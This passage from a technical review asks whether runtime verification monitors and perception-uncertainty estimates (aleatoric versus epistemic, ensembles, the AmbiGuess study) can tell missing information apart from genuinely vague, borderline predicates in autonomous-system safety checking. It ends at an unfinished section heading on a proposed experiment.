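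Listing histories soon becomes impractical. If someone could be in either doorway in each of 20 frames, there would be more than a million histories. Symbolic monitoring instead represents an unknown input with a symbol. If the person cannot move, the same symbol d stands for the distance in both frames. "Near, then not near" would require d to be both below the threshold and not below it, which is impossible. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, showed in theory and in experiments that symbolic monitoring is more precise than a straightforward form of abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with coarser descriptions such as ranges. However, *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026) notes that symbolic methods can take longer to run and can still give overly cautious results.

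Real sensors have related errors too. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) contrasts two models of sensor error. One gives every measurement its own independent error within fixed limits. The other follows an international standard on measurement accuracy and combines a constant but unknown offset with noise that varies between measurements.

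Suppose a rangefinder measures the distance to a person as 1.5 metres and then 1.2 metres, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent, the true distance is between 1.0 and 2.0 metres at first and between 0.7 and 1.7 metres later, so the person may have moved closer or further away. If the error is a constant offset, the person has moved exactly 0.3 metres closer. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* reports that separating the constant error from the noise improves precision, but that most monitors for noisy measurements assume independent errors.

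Ranges are convenient because a monitor only has to compute with their two ends. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) uses them this way and proves that its method is sound. For case E, though, the smallest range containing both possible distances runs from 0.6 to 2.8 metres. It includes the whole borderline zone, although nobody can be standing there, so the verdict set grows from {clearly true, clearly false} to all three outcomes.

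## Do existing runtime monitors confuse the two?

A monitor could confuse unknown and borderline cases in the logic that evaluates a formula, or earlier, when it converts a measurement or a classifier's score into the truth value of an atomic predicate. Most published theory concerns the logic, and much of it deals with ignorance of the future, which would remain even if every sensor were perfect.

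### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A formula of linear temporal logic describes a run that never ends, but a monitor has to report while the system is still running. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart devised the standard three-valued monitor for this situation. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, give its rule:

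- The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the events so far satisfies the formula.
- It is "false" if every possible continuation violates the formula.
- It is "?" if some continuations satisfy the formula and others violate it.

Their example is a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. In one run, the rover visits barrel 1 and finds no cut in it. At the next step it is at barrel 2 and also starts moving back to base, although it has detected no gamma radiation. After five steps, three requirements have three different verdicts:

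| Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At some point the rover finds a cut and signals a warning at the next step | ? |
| At some point the rover finds no cut in a barrel and goes on to the next one | true |
| The rover never moves back to base unless there is gamma radiation | false |

The monitor computes such verdicts with two automata, simple machines that read the events one at a time. One accepts the events as long as some continuation would satisfy the formula, and the other accepts them as long as some continuation would violate it. The verdict is "?" while both accept and becomes final once either stops accepting.

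The car's requirement is "always, not (P and M)", where P again stands for "a pedestrian is within two metres" and M for "the vehicle is moving". No finite drive can guarantee that this will always hold, so the verdict is "?" until a violation occurs. An empty street in perfect visibility therefore gets the same symbol as the street with the parked truck. Some requirements never get any other verdict, such as "whenever a pedestrian comes near, the car eventually stops", which could still turn out either way after any finite drive. Researchers disagree about which requirements count as monitorable, and Ferguson and colleagues developed their logic partly to compare the competing definitions.

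The working test for unknown cases includes what has yet to happen, so every "?" from this monitor is unknown. The theory cannot represent a borderline case, because an event is a set of atomic propositions and each proposition is either in the set or not. Someone or something must therefore decide whether the person with one foot on the scooter is a pedestrian before the monitor reads the event. If the answer is yes, the verdict for the moving car is "false" for the rest of the run. If the answer is no, the verdict remains "?", as it would on an empty street.

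Adding truth values has not changed this. *Predictive Semantics for Past-CTL Runtime Monitors* (Audrito, Stolz and Torta, 2022) describes the purpose of multi-valued logics in this field as separating "not enough information yet" from a final verdict. The paper's own logic, for swarms of devices such as drones, has six values. A formula can be false at the current event only, false from now on for one device, or false at every later event that the current one can influence. "True" has the same three grades. The grades show how long an answer will last, and none of them means that the answer is unclear.

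### What an observer can find out

The rule of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart allows for every imaginable continuation, while Bollig's allows for only those that fit a model of the system. Bollig's monitor answers "true" or "false" only when the observer knows the answer. In one of Bollig's examples, a system repeats a routine signal, interrupts it exactly once with either an "r" or an error, then resumes it forever. The requirement is that no error occurs. The verdict is "?" until the interruption. An error makes it "false", and an "r" makes it "true" because the model rules out a later error. Without the model, the monitor could never return "true".

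But waiting does not always help. In another of Bollig's systems, the observer cannot see the error, and the signals before and after it are the same as in a run without errors. A monitor for "no error ever occurs" would return "?" forever, even though the property is either true or false in every run.

In *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) give a more familiar example: nobody can tell whether a light bulb has burnt out until someone tries to turn it on. The paper is about designing fault detectors for systems such as satellites. It defines knowledge as Bollig does, so a detector knows a fact if that fact holds in every run that would have produced the same observations. The detector should raise the alarm as soon as the observations leave no doubt that there is a fault, which means it never raises one for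 a burnt-out bulb that nobody tries to turn on.

A permanently inconclusive verdict is therefore not evidence of a borderline case, because the observer may lack the right sensor or a reason to use the switch.

### Damaged records and the perfect trace

So far, the monitor has received a correct record, or trace, of whatever it can observe. Real traces often have gaps and errors. *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) catalogues the causes that researchers have identified. It begins with a "perfect" trace D and a degraded version D′. The last column of the table below gives what the monitor would find in D.

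| Cause | Example | In the perfect trace |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | A monitor that counts cancer patients may not read the diagnoses | Each patient's diagnosis |
| Anonymisation | A record gives an age only as 30 to 40 | The exact age |
| Deliberate noise | The publisher of a log adds random numbers to its values | The original values |
| Load shedding | An overloaded system replaces surplus events with a blank marker | The events themselves |
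| Sampling | A monitor follows only some of the objects in a program | The events for all objects |
| Corruption | A communication link fails and messages go missing | The missing messages |
| Faulty recording | One error message covers both disk and network failures | Which of the two failed |
| Imprecise measurement | A sensor reads 20 degrees, plus or minus 0.5 | One temperature |
| Mismatch with the requirement | The requirement concerns x and y, but the log gives only their sum | Both x and y |
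| Distributed systems | Copies of the same data disagree | The accurate version |

In every row, there is a definite fact that the monitor did not receive. For example, if a requirement depends on whether the temperature is above 20 degrees, a reading of 20 ± 0.5 leaves the verdict open, and a perfect thermometer would settle it. If the requirement said "warm" instead, even someone who knew that the temperature was exactly 20 degrees might be unable to say whether it was met, and the table includes no case of this kind.

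One example of faulty recording comes close to mixing unknown and borderline cases. Programmers give each log message a level such as "info", "warning" or "error", and the same message may have different levels in different parts of a program. Taleb and colleagues treat this as unreliable recording because a message at the wrong level may never reach the monitor. But "warning" and "error" are also rough categories, and some messages may lie between them, so two programmers could choose different levels without either making a mistake.

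Taleb and colleagues also sort the effects on the trace into eight cases. For instance, the trace may show exactly where an event is missing, or show that two events occurred but not in which order. If a rule requires event b to immediately follow every event a, and the trace has lost a b without leaving a sign, the monitor may report a violation that never happened. If a marker shows the gap, the monitor can return an inconclusive verdict instead. Ferguson and colleagues similarly model noise as operations that repeat, delete, swap or replace events in a trace, and each operation turns one definite sequence into another.

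In earlier work, Taleb and colleagues replaced each doubtful event with a "multi-event", a set of ordinary true-or-false valuations. If the monitor can determine only that a or b occurred, the set contains the valuations in which at least one of them did. Multi-events have the same form as the set E, which could represent either a hidden kerb or a vague word. An engineer could therefore represent the person with the scooter by a multi-event containing one valuation in which the person is a pedestrian and one in which they are not. The calculation would work, but the framework would treat the two valuations as possible worlds, only one of which is real.

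The survey by Taleb and colleagues includes work by David Basin and colleagues on checking compliance with policies when logs are incomplete or disagree. Their policy language has extra operators that can allow a rule to be worded so that the verdict does not depend on the missing or doubtful event. When one log records that an employee opened a file and another does not, the employee either opened it or did not, so at least one log is wrong or incomplete. But two people may label the scooter differently without either making an error. Designers who treated their labels as disagreeing logs would be looking for a mistake that might not exist.

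*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), a later work by Basin and colleagues, explicitly uses its third truth value for missing knowledge. The monitor evaluates formulas on "observations", which represent its partial knowledge of the system at a given time and may contain gaps that later disappear or turn out to contain events. Formulas evaluated on the system's complete behaviour are either true or false.

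### The rational monitor's extra verdicts

Ferrando and Malvone divide inconclusive verdicts more finely than most. Their rover's monitor sometimes cannot distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one type of radiation from another. They group the propositions it cannot tell apart. The monitor receives "true" for the group if all its members are true, "false" if all are false, and nothing if they differ. A barrel with a cut but no rust therefore produces no entry.

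This creates a further way for a formula to turn out, because a run may make it undefined as well as true or false. The verdict depends on which of these outcomes are still possible:

| Outcomes still possible | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | true |
| Violated | false |
| Undefined | undefined |
| Satisfied or undefined | unknown, but never violated |
| Violated or undefined | unknown, but never satisfied |
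| Satisfied, violated or undefined | unknown |

An "undefined" verdict can mark an unknown case, even though it looks like the best candidate for a borderline verdict because no later event can change it. Suppose the requirement is "there is a cut at the next step", and the next barrel has a cut but no rust. The monitor gets no entry for that step, so the verdict is "undefined" whatever happens afterwards. A monitor that could distinguish cuts from rust would return "true". The verdict results from a limit on what this monitor can see, so the case is unknown. Ferrando and Malvone address this limit with a "rational" monitor that can change its own visibility while it runs.

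A shallow groove that is not clearly a scratch or a cut would be a borderline case. In the framework, the full trace must already record the groove as a cut or not a cut before the monitor's limited view is considered, so none of the six verdicts could express doubt about whether the word "cut" applies.

### Numbers close to a threshold

Many monitors evaluate predicates by comparing a number with a limit, and return an inconclusive verdict if the uncertainty about the number includes the limit. Three works show different sources of that uncertainty:

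- *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* gives every reading a range. When a reading is missing, the monitor can use upper and lower bounds instead of an invented value.
- Ishii, Yonezaki and Goldsztejn (2016), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis*, simulate a continuous system and enclose its state in a range that provably contains the solution. Their monitor returns an inconclusive result if the chosen precision is not enough to decide the property.
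- *RobTL* (2022) estimates distances between a system's behaviours from simulated samples. A predicate is "unknown" if its threshold lies inside the confidence interval of the estimate, since the answer might then depend on which samples the simulation happened to produce.

All three cases have one correct number and an exact limit, so each inconclusive verdict is unknown, whether the remedy is a better sensor, more computation or more samples.

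The same arithmetic would work for a vague word. Suppose a monitor subtracts the threshold for "near" from a person's distance, so that a negative result means the person is near. If the sensor gives a distance of 1.3 to 1.7 metres and the threshold is exactly 1.4 metres, the result lies between −0.1 and 0.3. If instead the distance is exactly 1.5 metres, but any threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 metres would be an acceptable reading of "near", the result lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Both ranges include zero, so both verdicts are inconclusive. Someone who saw only the results could not tell which range came from the sensor and which from the word.

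### From a network's score to a third value

A perception monitor has to get its atomic predicates from a trained network, which is difficult to check. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out that many monitors can read the true state of a system directly, but a perception monitor cannot. The true state includes whether there is an object in front of the camera, which is what the network is supposed to determine. Engineers therefore look for indirect signs of error, such as disagreement with another sensor, a violation of physical laws, a sudden change between frames, or unusual activity inside the network.

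Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, sorted such monitors into those that draw on past experience, those that look for inconsistencies and those that estimate the network's confidence. Monitors that learn from past failures generally use an auxiliary network trained on cases in which the main network was right or wrong, so somebody must already have decided the right answers. If everyone with one foot on a scooter is labelled a pedestrian in the training data, then answering "cyclist" counts as a failure, as does missing someone in fog. The auxiliary network learns to predict both as failures.

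Cheng and colleagues give an example of turning a score into a third answer. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 received a score between 0.95 and 1 for some digit. Dividing the raw outputs by 3 before converting them to scores made the scores less extreme. A rule that reports any input with a top score below 0.6 as out-of-distribution (unlike the training data) then caught many of the clothing pictures.

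The rule gives the third answer when the top score is low, but a low top score can have other causes. Suppose someone writes a figure halfway between a 4 and a 9, and the network gives those two digits a score of 0.5 each. The rule reports the figure as out-of-distribution, although the training data may contain many like it.

### A monitor with several routes to "unknown"

The clearest documented mixture of the two causes is in *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), which uses 816 simulated trajectories through a maze. Five predicates, including "safe", "moving" and "at goal", describe each moment. Each has a value between −1 and +1, with positive values counting as true and negative values as false. The finished monitor is a logic circuit that works only with −1, 0 and +1, where 0 means "unknown".

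A predicate can reach the circuit as 0 in two ways. A sensor may fail, which Damera and colleagues imitated by masking predicates. Or the sensor may work perfectly and deliver a value close to 0, which rounding then turns into 0. As an illustration:

| What happened | Value for "moving" | Value in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor has failed | none | 0 |
| The robot is moving very slowly | +0.1 | 0 |

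The training labels also contain values of 0. Damera and colleagues calculated these labels from whole trajectories, so no sensor was missing and no future states remained to be observed. Rounding still made some labels "unknown" because the trajectory satisfied or violated the formula only by a small margin.

It is less clear that this confuses unknown with borderline. By the monitor's official definition, a value of +0.1 means that the robot is moving. The slow robot is therefore a settled case close to the line, not an unknown or borderline one, and rounding the value to 0 loses the answer. By the ordinary meaning of "moving", some very slow drifting may be borderline. The circuit's 0 can therefore stand for a missing fact, a known fact with a small margin, and perhaps a borderline case.

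Damera and colleagues designed the circuit this way because, if every gate has a certain property, replacing an input with 0 can make a definite verdict unknown but can never turn "true" into "false" or the reverse. Only 76% to 86% of the gates in the trained circuits had this property, so the guarantee did not fully cover them. Even so, when the training labels came from rounded predicates, masking one predicate did not reverse the verdict in 96.7% of time steps on average, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary recurrent network. The circuit was less accurate, with 64.0% of its verdicts correct, compared with 71.4% for the network.

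The guarantee applies to every 0 regardless of its cause, so testing the guarantee cannot reveal that 0s have different causes. An engineer responding to the verdict would want to know the cause, because a failed sensor needs repair and a slow robot does not.

### A monitor with a vision-language model

The driving monitor of Marques and colleagues uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. A small classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability that the planned path is unsafe. The verdict includes the label UNSAFE if the probability reaches one limit, and SAFE if it does not exceed another. Both limits depend on the scene and come from earlier examples with known outcomes. As an illustration, suppose that the limits are 0.2 for UNSAFE and 0.4 for SAFE:

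| Estimated probability that the path is unsafe | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | SAFE |
| 0.3 | SAFE and UNSAFE |
| 0.7 | UNSAFE |

Marques and colleagues use "ambiguity" for the share of verdicts that contain both labels, and suggest that a verdict with both labels could trigger a different response from a clear alarm. These cases are not borderline, because each planned path either leads to a collision in the simulator or does not.

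How often both labels appeared depended heavily on the design of the monitor. Marques and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested each version on the same frames, with two underlying models called Qwen and Cosmos:

| Version of the monitor | Both labels, Qwen | Both labels, Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 37.6% | 33.6% |
| Same limits for every scene | 18.6% | 21.3% |
| Final threshold shared by both labels | 6.1% | 5.2% |
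| Model's own answer scores instead of the small classifier | 89.4% | 89.3% |

The frames were equally ambiguous in every row, so the rate of inconclusive verdicts depends at least as much on the monitor as on the street scene. The version with the fewest double labels also missed more dangerous paths. With Qwen, it flagged 70.9% of all dangerous paths, while the complete version flagged 89.6%.

If engineers instead used the same method for the question "Is this person a pedestrian?", annotators would have to choose the labels for the earlier examples. The method could still ensure that the set usually contained the annotators' label. But some sets would contain both labels because visibility was poor, and others because annotators had labelled people with scooters differently.

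More detailed confidence scores do not remove this difficulty by themselves. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq et al., 2026) argues that a model monitoring a robot's safety should give a label and also indicate whether its prediction is reliable. The paper's measures include entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally probable. If a network gives "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" a probability of one half each, the entropy is 1 bit, whether the cause is fog or a scooter. The paper also measures calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. In a borderline case, a prediction can count as right only in the sense that it matches the label someone chose.

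### Sharp predicates and middling scores

One could answer that the logics don't confuse the two, because they assume sharp predicates from the start. Hoxha and colleagues define a predicate as true exactly when a number calculated from the state of the world is at least zero, and Damera and colleagues use the same kind of definition. Some theorems also depend on sharpness. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor returns "true" or "false", a monitor with perfect information would return the same verdict, and their proof assumes that each proposition in the full trace is either true or false.

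This defence works for the logics, but an engineer who connects them to a camera still has to turn the requirement that no pedestrian be near the car into a number with a limit. A network's score is the obvious choice. The other answer is that the confusion enters here, when the engineer decides that a score near the middle means "undecided". A score of 0.5 can come from fog or from training data that label half the people with one foot on a scooter as pedestrians. Once the score has become ½, any formula built on it treats the two causes the same way.

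The two answers are compatible, since they concern different stages of the same pipeline. There is still little evidence that real monitors confuse unknown with borderline. The circuit of Damera and colleagues mainly merges missing values with small margins, and the monitor of Marques and colleagues checks a condition that has no borderline cases. None of these works documents a monitor in use that mistook a borderline case for missing information.

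A middling score is also an unreliable sign of a borderline case. If the training data always labeled people on scooters as pedestrians, the network may give the person with one foot on the ground a score of 0.99. The monitor then returns a definite verdict, and its output doesn't show that it was unclear whether the word "pedestrian" applied. Kapoor and colleagues' system has a fixed distance limit and no third value, so it would give every borderline case a definite answer.

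None of these works reports how many inconclusive verdicts were unknown and how many were borderline. In the experiments of Hoxha and colleagues and of Marques and colleagues, the borderline share is zero by design. Damera and colleagues knew which predicates they had masked, but their results do not separate the zeros caused by masking from those caused by rounding. For a camera on a real street, people would have to review the inconclusive frames with the best information available and record which cases they still could not settle.

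## Can a perception network tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one?

A network may give someone a score of 0.5 for "pedestrian" because annotators disagreed about similar people, or because its training data contain nobody similar. Machine-learning researchers call the uncertainty aleatoric ("relating to chance") if the input does not determine the label, and epistemic ("relating to knowledge") if the network was trained on too little data. An input is ambiguous if it supports more than one label, and unfamiliar if it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

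*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard introduction, treats aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible in principle. On that account, an engineer could use the two estimates to decide whether collecting more images is worthwhile. Treating epistemic uncertainty as a sign of an unknown case and aleatoric uncertainty as a sign of a borderline one goes beyond that account.

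### Two numbers from several networks

The usual way to estimate the two is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Such a group is called an ensemble. The calculation uses entropy (0 bits for a certain label, 1 bit for an even split between two):

- total uncertainty = the entropy of the networks' average prediction;
- aleatoric uncertainty = the average entropy of their separate predictions;
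- epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty.

As an illustration, suppose two networks have to decide whether a handwritten figure is a 4 or a 9:

| Input | Probability of a 4, network 1 | Probability of a 4, network 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average prediction is 0.5 for every input, so the total uncertainty is always 1 bit. Both networks predict 0.5 for A, but for B they make opposite predictions, each with full certainty. *JUCAL* (2026) compares such disagreement to several doctors giving contradictory diagnoses. For C, each prediction has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement.

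The arithmetic limits what the two numbers can show. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, point out that if the aleatoric part is at its maximum, the epistemic part has to be zero. So if both networks give an unfamiliar symbol a probability of 0.5, all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If both confidently classify the symbol as a 4, the formula gives no uncertainty. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, add that however strange the input, disagreement among M networks can contribute at most log M, which is 2.32 bits for five networks.

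### The 2022 study of truly ambiguous images

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, tested whether supervisors, which are programs that flag unreliable predictions, can detect ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones. They define an input as truly ambiguous if even an ideal expert, and not just a badly trained network, would give more than one class a probability above zero after considering everything the input shows.

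Existing test sets contained too few such images. From the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Weiss and colleagues took the 300 with the highest entropy and looked through them by hand. They judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous. The others included clear digits that the network had simply failed to recognise. They therefore built a generator called AmbiGuess, which works in four steps:

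1. For each pair of classes, such as 3 and 8, it trains an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses an image to a point on a plane and redraws the image from that point. The training pushes the two classes into separate clusters with a gap between them.
2. It picks points in the gap and redraws them, which tends to produce images with features of both classes. It favours areas where a small move changes the image a lot, so that the results vary.
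3. Another network, trained alongside the autoencoder, estimates how probable each class is at that point. The image might get the label "55% a 3, 45% an 8".
4. It discards images whose two probabilities are too far apart. The limit was 0.25 for test images and 0.4 for training images.

Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders per pair and produced 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images in the style of MNIST. They produced the same number of each in the style of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags.

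Weiss and colleagues then trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images. On the ambiguous digits, the classifiers' top choice was right only 53% of the time, but their top two choices were the intended pair 95% of the time. For classifiers trained on ordinary digits alone, the top two choices were the intended pair 32% of the time. An ambiguous image is therefore often unfamiliar too, unless the training data include others like it. They used the mixture so that the ambiguous test images would be familiar.

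They tested 16 supervisors with four network architectures, training each network five times. The score was the probability that a supervisor ranks a randomly chosen difficult image above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Corrupted images were ordinary ones with added disturbances that were meant to leave the right label unchanged. Nine of the 16 supervisors show the pattern:

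| Supervisor | Ambiguous digits | Corrupted digits | Ambiguous fashion | Corrupted fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network's prediction | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Ensemble, disagreement only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Random switching-off of units, disagreement only | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Predictions from each layer (Dissector) | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
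| Distance to own class compared with other classes (DSA) | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Distance to typical training activity (MDSA) | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Density of similar training activity (LSA) | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder's redrawing error | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

The seven supervisors left out of the table also use a network's class scores. Three of them use a single prediction, for example by measuring the gap between its two highest class scores. Six of the seven scored at least 0.90 on ambiguous images in both collections. The other, which counts how often the answer changes when units are switched off at random, scored 0.79 and 0.76.

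Supervisors that use the network's class scores were best at detecting ambiguous images, while those that measure distance from the training data were best at detecting corrupted ones. LSA's score of 0.17 means it usually ranked ambiguous digits as *less* surprising than ordinary digits. Results for invalid images, such as a shoe shown to a digit classifier, were similar to those for corrupted images. MDSA scored 0.98 and 0.95 on invalid images, compared with 0.79 and 0.74 for the entropy of one network's prediction. Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several different supervisors.

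The row for ensemble disagreement fits the textbook division poorly. Disagreement is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, yet it detected the ambiguous digits, which were familiar, exactly as well as the corrupted ones.

Each score compares one kind of difficult image with ordinary images. The study did not test whether any combination of supervisors could distinguish ambiguous images from corrupted ones, although high entropy with low surprise would be a natural sign of ambiguity. It also included no human judgements. The researchers found most of the digits they inspected convincing, but conceded that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most of the fashion classes. For example, a camera would not produce an overlay of a shoe and a bag in normal use.

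*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) has since reported human judgements of similar images. Its dataset contains 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 generated digits chosen to divide opinion. But the participants had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, so they could not answer that an image was blurred or lay between two digits.

### Can the two estimates be separated in practice?

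If the two estimates measure different things, they should not always rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* with 19 methods on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can divide into the two estimates. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

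Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of an ordinary network's prediction and a distance from typical training images, much the same combination that the 2022 results suggest. The distance measure detected corrupted photographs best, but its developers' method tunes it on the same kind of corruptions as those in the test, and its advantage vanished when the corruption was one level stronger.

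de Jong and colleagues object that correlation is a poor test. If difficult images are also rare, two perfect estimates would be correlated too. They instead changed one source of uncertainty at a time. To change the epistemic part, they trained networks on anything from 1% to 100% of the data. To change the aleatoric part, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. A good estimate should follow its own source and ignore the other.

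Each estimate usually tracked its own source of uncertainty but also responded to the other. The best result came from an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its epistemic estimate hardly responded to shuffled labels (correlation 0.015), but its aleatoric estimate tracked the amount of training data (correlation 0.947). When de Jong and colleagues adapted ImageNet-pretrained networks to CIFAR-10, both unwanted correlations were above 0.9. This matters because many perception systems start from a pretrained network. These results are also averages over whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues warn that they do not guarantee that the two kinds of uncertainty are separated correctly for a single image, which is what a monitor needs.

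Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, and measured their uncertainty on individual images, 20% of which were photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but so did many ordinary images, and epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers. Aldomà and colleagues recommend separately estimating how probable the input itself is, and treating doubt about this as a third kind of uncertainty.

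*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) changes the training so that separate parts of a network produce the two estimates. One part learns to predict avoidable errors and the other persistent disagreement about labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. However, the epistemic estimate can vanish as networks grow, according to *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), which compares 20 combinations of methods on three medical datasets.

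A network can therefore often detect ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones, particularly if it uses a different method for each. The standard formula does not reliably show which of the two applies to a given image.

### Is the division itself coherent?

Poor estimates may be only part of the trouble. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), that researchers use two words for more than two things. "Aleatoric" has referred to:

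- the uncertainty that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited data;
- the randomness of the process that produced the training data;
- the randomness of the data used to evaluate the model;
- the average entropy of the separate predictions, as in the formula.

These can coincide but generally differ. The formula's number is at best an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and Bickford Smith and colleagues show that this estimate can be far off when data are limited, even for very simple models.

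They propose starting from a decision and the losses that could follow from it, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. For example, suppose that stopping the car needlessly has a loss of 1, driving on when someone is behind the truck has a loss of 20, and the probability that someone is there is one half. Stopping has an expected loss of 0.5 and driving on has an expected loss of 10, so the uncertainty is 0.5. Looking behind the truck would reduce it to 0 by allowing the right choice every time. A thousand more training images of parked trucks might not reduce it at all. How much of the uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on the losses, the learning method and the way of gathering information.

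Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a related point with a small example. Inputs are either plain or special. The label of a plain input is a fresh coin toss, while the labels of all special inputs depend on one hidden coin that was tossed only once. The training data contain only plain inputs, and the network has to label a special one.

Anyone who knew how the hidden coin fell would know the label, so the formula counts the full bit of uncertainty as epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training data would remove. But no number of plain examples would show how the coin fell, although one special example would. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty therefore contradicts its usual definition.

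Young's remedy is to divide epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. In practice, the difference is a matter of degree. If one example in 10,000 is special, a sample of a few hundred will reveal almost nothing about such examples. A company that records only in daylight could face a similar problem when its cars start driving at night.

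### Why "aleatoric" does not mean "borderline"

Suppose someone writes a 4 and then smudges it, so that it could now be a 4 or a 9. The writer meant a 4, but the page no longer shows this. Now suppose a program draws a crisp shape exactly midway between a 4 and a 9. Nobody meant it as either, and there may be no fact about which digit it is. If annotators split evenly between 4 and 9 on both images, a network trained on many such examples should give each digit a probability of one half. The aleatoric estimate would be 1 bit in both cases, so it would not distinguish the smudged digit, which is unknown, from the midway shape, which is borderline.

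Whether there is a correct digit can depend on the question as well as on the shape. If someone had drawn the midway figure in an account book and meant a 4, then 4 would be the correct answer to "which digit did the writer mean?", but "which digit does this shape resemble more?" might still have no answer. AmbiGuess images have no writer, so only the question about shape applies to them.

Weiss and colleagues' definition of true ambiguity covers both unknown and borderline cases. One of their examples is an ultrasound image that does not show enough to decide whether a patient has cancer. The patient either has cancer or does not, and another examination might show which. Another example is a vehicle that could be a pick-up or an SUV. A closer look would help if the vehicle is just far away, but one that combines features of both designs may be borderline even from a metre away.

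Calling aleatoric uncertainty irreducible hides this difference. de Jong and colleagues recommend asking a human when an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar, and taking a new picture when the object is not visible. They class the second case as aleatoric, even though the new picture is meant to remove the uncertainty, which is irreducible only if one has to rely on the old picture. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

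A sharper camera can help only if the detail missing from the image is still present in the scene. It would resolve the ambiguity in a blurred photograph of a clear 4, but not in the smudged 4, because the original line is no longer on the paper and one would have to ask the writer. A sharper image of the midway shape would only show more precisely that it is midway.

The two distinctions cut across each other. What an ideal pair of estimates would report depends on what the training data contain:

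| Input | Many similar examples, with mixed labels | Hardly any similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Person hidden by fog (unknown) | mostly aleatoric | at least partly epistemic |
| Person with one foot on a scooter (borderline) | mostly aleatoric | at least partly epistemic |

The rows are identical, so even a perfect separation of aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty would not separate unknown from borderline.

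Human disagreement has the same limitation. Mucsányi and colleagues used the spread of annotators' labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty, and most methods' estimates had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with it. Even a method with a perfect correlation would predict where annotators disagree without identifying the reason they disagree.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

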